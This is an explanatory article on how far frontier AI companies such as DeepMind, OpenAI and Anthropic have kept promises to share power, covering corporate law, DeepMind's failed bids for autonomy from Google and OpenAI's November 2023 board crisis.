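# Promises by frontier AI companies to share power and serve the common interest, and how far they have been kept

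## What it means for an AI company to give up power

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI. Several of them have said that their technology is too important for one company to control or run purely for profit, and have promised to give part of their power to others, such as a charity, a group of trustees, outside inspectors or the public.

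An AI company could announce that it is giving up power and do nothing more. It could also change who appoints its directors, which is a much bigger step because directors can dismiss a chief executive. Most promises fall somewhere between the two, and judging them requires knowing who held the power to begin with.

### Who runs a company

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's board of directors in charge of its business, unless the certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the board, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, who makes the daily decisions. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and in their interest, not for personal gain. According to *The Delaware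 Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, but courts otherwise defer to the business judgment of directors who meet those duties.

A shareholder's voting power need not match their share of the equity. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* describes how founders at Alphabet and Meta kept control with a minority of the equity by holding shares that carry extra votes.

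An ordinary company has limited room to put the public first. In 2010 a Delaware court held that the directors of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had to promote the company's value for its stockholders because they had chosen a for-profit form. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) cites the ruling as settled law. In practice, the courts' deference gives managers some leeway. Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that managers can get away with sacrificing profit if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. A company that expects to forgo a great deal of money, openly and for years, needs some other arrangement.

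### The forms a promise can take

The arrangements on offer differ most in who can undo them. The table runs from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Form | What it consists of | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | A mission statement or public pledge | Whoever speaks for the company, at any time |
| Company policy | Written rules, for instance on testing a model before release | Management or the board |
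| Advisory body | Outsiders who review plans and give advice | Whoever convened it; management can also ignore the advice |
| Special share or trust | Shares that let people with no stake in the profits elect directors | Shareholders, by whatever majority the documents require |
| Nonprofit control | A charity whose board appoints and removes the company's directors | The charity's board, subject to a state attorney general |
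| Duty that a public authority can enforce | A statute, a court order or a signed agreement with an official | The authority, a court or the legislature |

A company can change a statement of intent without anyone's consent, and perhaps without anyone noticing. Ebrahim compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). The filing for 2022 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make a financial return. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI had removed both the word "safely" and the line about financial return. Policies are nearly as easy to change. Anthropic relaxed its safety rules in February 2026, citing what competitors might release.

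For the arrangements further down the table, the specific terms matter more than the category. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company, elects a majority of the company's directors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can rewrite the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Patagonia, the clothing company, uses a similar kind of trust, but that trust holds every voting share and a nonprofit holds all the others, so there are no investors who could vote to remove it. Patagonia could do this because it did not need to raise billions of dollars from outsiders.

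### Public benefit corporations and charities

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with ordinary investors. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's good in the long run. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each of the three should get. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight or a fifth, and Delaware's courts have offered no guidance on how to strike the balance.

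The reporting duty is light. The board chooses the objectives for the public benefit and the standards for measuring progress. At least once every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of those objectives and standards, facts about its progress, and an assessment of how well it has done. It doesn't have to publish the statement unless its own certificate or bylaws require it.

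Outsiders cannot sue either, because under the statute directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve, which in Anthropic's case means humanity. Stockholders can sue over the balancing, but only if together they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth at least $2 million. An ordinary Delaware corporation has no minimum holding for suits on the company's behalf, as Open Casebook notes. For companies this large, the two thresholds are very far apart. When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, 2% of its stock was worth $7.6 billion. Since it listed that November, stockholders have needed only $2 million of stock to sue.

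A plaintiff who meets the threshold still faces a hard case. The directors win if they were informed and disinterested, unless the decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A willing plaintiff may also be hard to find. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, says that stockholders might sue Anthropic's trustees for harming the company but would presumably not sue them for permitting unsafe and profitable strategies. The same is true of directors, though a stockholder who bought shares to hold them to the mission might sue.

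Leaving the PBC form has also become easier. According to Potter Anderson, the change required approval from 90% of each class of stock under the 2013 law and two-thirds of the voting stock under later rules. Since July 2020, a simple majority has been enough unless the company's certificate requires more. PBC status therefore lets directors put the mission ahead of profit and protects them when they do, but it does very little to make them do so.

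A charity, by contrast, has no shareholders. Its directors commonly choose their own successors and owe their duties to the charity's purposes. Typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. The attorney general acts for the public, has no financial stake in the business, and can influence its decisions. OpenAI, for example, dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control over the company after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general will always have the will, means or political influence to act, and if they do not, hardly anyone else can.

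### Commitment or drift

A company that needs investors' money may still limit its own power because its founders foresee pressure from investors and want to make it unable to give in. They arrange in advance for decisions to be made by people who gain nothing by yielding. Others can then trust the company's promise because the company can no longer easily break it.

The record of foundation-owned firms, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, gives this some support. Studies reviewed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found such firms relatively successful financially, and scholars credit them with resisting short-term pressure or preserving a mission. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. The charitable trust that holds roughly 80% of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate maker, exists to fund a school from Hershey's earnings. The foundation that controls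 Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, likewise uses the company's money to fund research and other causes. Both want profits, as other shareholders do. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, may need to turn profits down, because its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.

The rival expectation is called amoral drift, a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined for listed companies. A bidder offers a high price for a well-behaved company because it plans to make more money by running the company less ethically. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so feels no responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to keep control of their company expect this and adopt the profitable, harmful strategy themselves. Many directors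 also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

The Harvard note extends the argument to private AI companies, which don't have dispersed shareholders. It says the danger there comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Start-ups are short of cash, so they pay scarce engineers, and sometimes providers of computing power, in equity. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, and the value of employees' holdings rose with it. Rules that shield a board from shareholders do not protect it from staff who can quit or a supplier that can switch off the servers. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, some 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for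 Microsoft, and he was back within days.

The note considers a few remedies and finds problems with each. A company could tie employees' shares to safety results, but someone would have to measure those results, and the shares would pay out after about three years, while some harms might take decades to appear. It could also issue bonds that convert into equity if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings, but few investors would buy such bonds.

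The note explains persuasively how pressure reaches a board, but its prediction rests heavily on one episode, and its account of that episode is admittedly speculative. Engineers could also use the leverage it describes either for or against safety. If they are scarce enough to bring back a chief executive, they are scarce enough to stop a company from abandoning a safety commitment if they want to, though their equity makes this less likely.

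Fried and Reiter reply instead that people appointed to guard a mission may do too much as well as too little. Their main case is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the company's "social mission". In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller. Boycotts, divestments and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, despite the directors' decision, Unilever gave the seller what it needed to keep selling in Israel permanently. A later owner changed the bylaws to impose term limits that disqualified the chair and two other directors. The ousted directors are challenging the change in court.

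Fried and Reiter take this as a warning to investors, but their sample of three companies (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic) is too small to show how often such arrangements go wrong in either direction. Ben & Jerry's gives mixed evidence on whether a company can really give power away. Its directors did not drift from their mission, and they used their power in ways that badly hurt the owner. But they failed to get the outcome they wanted, and the owner eventually found a way around a board that it had for years treated as beyond its reach.

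### Four tests

The same questions can therefore go to any promise of this kind, whatever its legal form.

1. **Who holds the power now?** The answer has to name a person or body, and a document that covers the decision at issue. A right to elect directors does not settle who decides whether to release a dangerous model. On that point Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements for deferring to the board.
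2. **Can the company take it back?** "The company" includes its founders, managers and investors. What counts is the vote they would need, who controls those votes, and whether anyone outside knows the figure.
3. **Did anyone use the power when using it was costly?** A veto over a product that nobody much wanted to sell reveals little. Costs that matter include lost revenue, a late model, and the departure of investors or staff.
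4. **Did a decision come out differently because of it?** Use and effect can come apart. OpenAI's board used its power in 2023 at enormous risk to the company, and the chief executive kept his job.

Whether a decision changed is by far the hardest of these for outsiders to establish, because it means comparing what the company did with what it would otherwise have done, which usually only insiders know. If managers drop the plans they expect an overseer to refuse, it may never have to refuse anything. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts behind closed doors for about two decades, according to Fried and Reiter, so the lack of public conflict did not mean the directors were idle. Outsiders can just as easily overestimate an overseer's influence, since a company might delay a model that was not ready and credit its safety committee. Disclosure rules do not help much.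 Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", since companies have to publish so little.

Official filings and sworn testimony deserve the most weight, because lying in them can bring legal penalties, but they have gaps. A certificate of incorporation records who may appoint directors but not why they chose a particular one, and a witness in a lawsuit often favors one side. Company statements come next. They are good evidence of what a company promised but weaker evidence that it kept its word, since the company decides what to disclose. Reports from unnamed sources rank last, although they are sometimes the only account of what happened in a boardroom. Such reports are much stronger evidence when several reporters, working independently, give the same account.

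When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, for example, it accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it. Press reports, on which Fried and Reiter largely rely, listed worries about safety among the motives. An independent review, whose findings OpenAI published, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety. If the press reports are right, directors tried to defend the mission and lost, but if the review is right, the mission may have had little to do with the dismissal. None of the three accounts is sworn testimony, so this evidence establishes that Altman was dismissed and returned, but not why the board dismissed him.

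## DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to limit an owner's power over AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build AGI. In January 2014 they sold it to Google for a reported £400 million. Google became DeepMind's only shareholder, so any limit on Google's power needed Google's consent. Google promised the founders such a limit as part of the sale, and they spent years afterwards asking for a stronger one.

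### The ethics board

Hassabis did not need to sell DeepMind. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, the company had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who did not take part in the negotiations, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that to the best of his knowledge Google's bid was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise. If he is right, the promise changed DeepMind's choice of buyer, and the company's shareholders accepted less money because of it.

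Hodson reported that the two companies had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create, so that Google could not take it over on its own. Hodson's source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

Without the contract's text, it is hard to judge whether Google could have changed it alone. One side normally cannot, but Google owned DeepMind, and a parent company can usually replace its subsidiary's directors and have the new ones agree to an amendment, unless somebody else, such as the founders personally, has a right under the contract to object. It is also unclear who would have decided that a system counted as AGI. Under the reported terms, the board had no control over anything DeepMind built before that point, however powerful or profitable.

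The evidence is also thin. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but his description of the agreement came from one person "familiar with the transaction". Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer his detailed questions about it. A board that included the founders would have given them a say over AGI, but would have been less neutral than the one Tallinn described.

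The best evidence that the board existed comes from Hassabis, who told The Guardian in January 2016 that DeepMind had convened it. He said that it was internal and confidential, that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet. A year later a spokesperson stressed the importance of bringing in independent experts from outside AI, but named none. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the slow start, arguing that the board was meant for long-term problems and that doing the work well mattered more than doing it quickly. No decision by the board has become public, so it may have influenced DeepMind in private or done almost nothing.

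### The plan for a separate company

DeepMind's founders began looking for a stronger arrangement in 2015, the year Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI partly in response to Google's lead. The main accounts of the talks that followed are Parmy Olson's 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal and Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis.

One proposal was a nine-member board with three people from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three from outside. If all nine voted, either company would have needed two of the three outsiders to win. The outsiders would have mattered only if Alphabet could neither choose them nor use its shares to abolish the board after losing a vote.

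Under a later proposal, DeepMind would become what its founders called a "global interest company". Legally, it would be a company limited by guarantee, a form that British charities and clubs often use. Such a company has no shares, and so no shareholders. Instead it has members, who each promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if it closes with unpaid debts. The members normally choose the directors, though the company's articles (its constitution) can give that power to someone else. The articles can also require the company to spend any surplus on its stated purpose. Changing the articles takes three-quarters of the members' votes, and a company's founders can make particular clauses even harder to change.

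This would have removed the basis of Google's control over DeepMind. Alphabet might have become a member, appointed some directors or bought a licence to use the research, but it would have had only the rights it negotiated. It could no longer have sold DeepMind or replaced its whole board. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes Olson's report at length, says the founders believed that a single corporation should not control technology as powerful as what they were researching.

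Google had clear reason to refuse the founders' plan, under which it would have given up ownership of a laboratory that still needed its money. It had paid hundreds of millions for DeepMind and was covering its losses, which according to Hodson came to £282 million in 2017. DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million that year and spent £200 million on staff alone. Patagonia's owners made a similar sacrifice when they permanently gave up their shares, but they still owned their company at the time, whereas DeepMind's founders had already sold theirs.

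They responded by looking for outside money, which would have let them threaten to leave. They could not have taken DeepMind's software or name with them, so the threat depended on how many researchers would follow. Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power, because many employees felt more attached to him and his mission than to Google, and Google would not have wanted them to end up at Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff later used the same kind of leverage to bring Altman back. Alphabet also had some leverage. A source told Hodson that it had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hassabis eventually stayed, and DeepMind remained part of Alphabet.

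Google called off the talks in 2021. In late April, Hassabis told staff that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* identifies this board as the Advanced Technology Review Council and includes DeepMind's reply claiming "operational autonomy". DeepMind may well have had that, since Hodson had found in 2019 that Google rarely interfered with its work. But Google could withdraw that autonomy, and the council gave Google executives a say over DeepMind's most sensitive work. It is not publicly known whether the 2014 agreement is still in force.

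### Reviewers from outside

DeepMind did once give named outsiders real access to its work. In February 2016 it set up a health division, led by Suleyman, whose main product was Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The app needed patient records from Britain's National Health Service, so Suleyman appointed a panel of unpaid Independent Reviewers. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised the design in comments to the Science Media Centre because the reviewers had unfettered access and their own budget, and were not bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

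The reviewers were willing to criticise DeepMind. In their first annual report, they wrote that the division did not share its data with Google as far as they could tell, but warned that public suspicion of the link could delay or undermine its work (Digital Health, *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, 2017). DeepMind Health (2017) responded with a list of changes it was making, so the criticism had some effect, at least by the company's own account. In 2018 the reviewers asked DeepMind to be clearer about how it intended to make money, and Huppert wrote in the foreword that "good enough" would not do for a company so close to Google (quoted in BloombergQuint, *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, 2018).

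But the panel could not block anything. Mike Bracken, a member, resigned in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert thought the freedom to speak publicly made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

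In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later the news broke that DeepMind Health would become part of it. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. Two years earlier Suleyman had promised that patient data would never be linked with Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. The panel that reviewed DeepMind Health had no such power to refuse, and it ended without having had a say in the move to Google, the most important decision about the division.

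Google's own attempt to set up an outside body was much shorter. In late March 2019 it named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Under pressure from its staff, Google dissolved the council in early April, just over a week after announcing it and before it had met.

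### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

Staff pressure had also produced Google's most specific promise. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI. Google responded by adopting AI Principles, which committed it not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles were only company policy, and Google removed that commitment in February 2025. In the announcement, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on it.

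In April 2026, fourteen months after the change, Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Outsiders can't tell whether this would have broken the old pledge, because that depends on what the military does with the models. But with the pledge in place, Google would have had to refuse the deal, negotiate exceptions or defend an apparent breach. Refusing could have meant losing military business. Anthropic kept its own restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

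This time the protests failed. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal internally. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist there, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". A group in the London office began a union drive in May, the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a British conciliation service.

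Google's staff were able to stop or change things in 2018 and 2019 but not in 2026, perhaps partly because unhappy researchers now have somewhere else to go. Employees told Nolan that many colleagues were leaving for rivals that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich when those companies did. Each departure hurts Google, but it also leaves fewer people inside to object.

### DeepMind's place inside Google

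DeepMind has become less separate from Google. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet had already moved DeepMind out of "Other Bets", the part of its accounts for more speculative businesses, because other divisions were using DeepMind's technology.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis's message to staff, describes Hassabis's new role as advising Kavukcuoglu and the other managers and working with Pichai on strategy, whereas a company's chair usually leads its board. Kavukcuoglu therefore has authority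 over DeepMind's models, and he answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's founders have enough votes to elect that board even if every other shareholder opposes them.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in its research. Google also had commercial reasons for a change of management, since it had repeatedly missed release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model and several prominent researchers had left for competitors.

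A second change, later that month, bears more directly on safety. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a plan to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to Google's lobbying and public policy department in early September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email. The team assesses the risks of Gemini models, including whether they could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting dangers in new models. Management offered assurances about the team's access, headcount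 and publishing.

Google had argued for the opposite arrangement in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind so that they would "be closer to where the models are built", according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. In 2022 it had put the team that checked its products against the AI Principles into the compliance unit of the same global affairs department. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users, and Google later broke up the team. The new team may fare better, but no outside body can require Google to make sure that it does.

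Hassabis has told staff that AGI felt close and that handing over daily management would give him time to "help influence what is to come". There is a good argument for relying on influence, since he had already spent years seeking a legal structure without getting one. The Ethics Board's reported powers would have begun only with AGI, while an adviser whom the chief executive trusts can affect what the company builds before then. Such an adviser also learns about plans early, when they are easier to change. But this influence lasts only as long as Pichai, or his successor, wants to listen. Outsiders cannot tell how often Pichai listens. In the one case where Hassabis's position is public, the weapons pledge, he supported giving up the restriction.

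On the day Hassabis changed roles, Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation focused on scientific discovery, with several colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him telling the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will be one of its investors and supply its cloud computing.

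## OpenAI's Charter and the board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI began with no owner or shareholders, and so had the independence that DeepMind's founders had sold and were trying to win back. In its founding announcement in December 2015, it called itself a non-profit research company that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015).

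Altman later testified that the founders did not want any one person in charge of AGI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He said that Musk had nevertheless asked for total control of any for-profit arm, at least initially, and had suggested that control might pass to his children when he died. Altman was defending himself against a lawsuit by Musk when he testified, so he had a reason to tell the story this way.

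OpenAI's founding announcement now reads slightly differently than it did in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quote OpenAI as wanting to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The edit may only have been meant to fix an awkward phrase, but OpenAI could make it without anyone's consent.

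OpenAI's fullest promises are in its Charter, published in April 2018. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. It also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter also includes a stop-and-assist clause about helping a rival that gets close to AGI first.

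These promises are weaker than they sound. Nobody can sue on behalf of humanity, and in practice the sentence about fiduciary duty added little to what OpenAI's directors already owed as directors of a charity. The clause on power is about uses of AI, so it does not clearly limit how much power OpenAI may gather, and OpenAI decides what counts as "unduly". The Charter also said that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge and would need substantial resources, which was in tension with its promise to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and that tension mattered later.

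The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That year the company published a set of principles in which it promised to resist AI's potential to consolidate power "in the hands of the few". The news site index.vn compared the two texts and found that the newer one has fewer commitments about OpenAI's own conduct and more suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry.

In June 2023, before the board dismissed him, Altman gave a more concrete reason to trust the company. When asked at a Bloomberg conference why the public should trust him, he said that it should not trust any one person, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

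### The structure of 2019

The board's power came from a structure that OpenAI adopted in March 2019. OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing and could not raise that much as a charity, so it set up a business, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money, and put the charity in charge of that business.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a form of business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the returns but do not manage anything. The charity owned the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. The charity's board therefore controlled the business, and investors had no vote. OpenAI later added a holding company and moved its operations into OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority economic interest. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*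 explains that the charity still controlled the business under this structure.

According to OpenAI (2019), only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for instance over payouts, only directors without a stake could vote. Investors had no right to appoint a director, but Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was one of the investors.

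Every investor and employee also signed an agreement, highlighted in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork, that the Charter came first even if they lost their whole stake. The agreement gave the Charter more force than a mission statement usually has, because investors who had signed it could hardly complain when the board gave up profit for the mission. But it did not let outsiders demand that the board do so. The partnership also capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to the charity.

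The last safeguard concerned Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). VentureBeat reports that Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and that the charity's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The board's few members could therefore have cut off OpenAI's largest investor from its most valuable future systems, but they never did. Since 2025, an independent panel of experts has had to verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

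All these rules depended on a board able to use its powers. The board had eight members in March 2019 and six in November 2023, after Hoffman and several others had left. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws let a majority add or remove directors, according to *Non-profit motives*, a November 2023 article. The independent directors could therefore remove Altman if Sutskever gave them a fourth vote.

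### Five days in November

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He said in an October 2025 deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and that a series of board departures had led to this. At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

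On Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman's lack of candour with the board was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no example. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers, including the director of research, were leaving too.

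Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would betray the mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner has publicly disputed that recollection and denied arranging the call. The talks soon ended because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles.

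Murati wanted Altman back and pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. On Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could also take on large numbers of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar's report on the 2026 testimony of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

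On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. About 500 of some 770 employees had signed by that morning, and the number soon passed 700. Murati signed first and Sutskever also signed, according to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, which draws on interviews with about 260 people, as summarised in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever later testified he had signed to try to save the company from destruction.

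Many of the signatories also had money at stake. OpenAI was already preparing the share sale of February 2024, in which employees could sell some of their holdings to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, and a collapse of the company would have ended it. Staff may have signed out of fear for their colleagues, their research or their savings, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of signatures.

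Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back, and by the next day the outline of a new board was public. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, left the board, while the fourth, D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats.

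### Legal power and practical power

In law, OpenAI's 2019 structure worked as designed throughout the five days, and nobody overruled the board. Microsoft and the staff had no vote, and no court intervened. The reversal required the directors' consent, because only they could reinstate Altman and appoint their successors. They could legally have refused and stayed on the board.

The directors could not make people work for them. OpenAI's employees were free to resign, and California law makes it hard for a company to stop them from joining a competitor. Microsoft offered them jobs, had the money to pay them and ran the servers on which OpenAI trained its models. It also held a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified he had wanted to be sure of access to the intellectual property because Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". The 2019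 rules had excluded AGI from that licence, but AGI did not exist in 2023, so the exclusion gave the board no bargaining power.

The threat worked because Microsoft had enough computing power for the 700 researchers and engineers to continue their work. Microsoft also had the technology, but it needed them because few of its own people knew how to improve it. Nadella did not want to carry out the plan. According to The American Bazaar, he said he feared that employees would leave "en masse", which would have been bad for both companies. Courthouse News reports that he was also trying to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

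No one can know how many of the signatories would have left. Signing a letter alongside nearly all one's colleagues is much easier than changing employer. But people with different positions in the dispute believed the company was in real danger. Murati, who had criticised Altman, testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, changed sides because he shared this fear.

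Microsoft, the largest investor, also influenced the choice of directors, from which the 2019 structure had excluded investors. GeekWire describes messages, shown at the 2026 trial, in which Microsoft executives and Altman discussed possible members of the board, which oversees the chief executive, in the days after his dismissal. It is less clear how far the old directors followed their suggestions.

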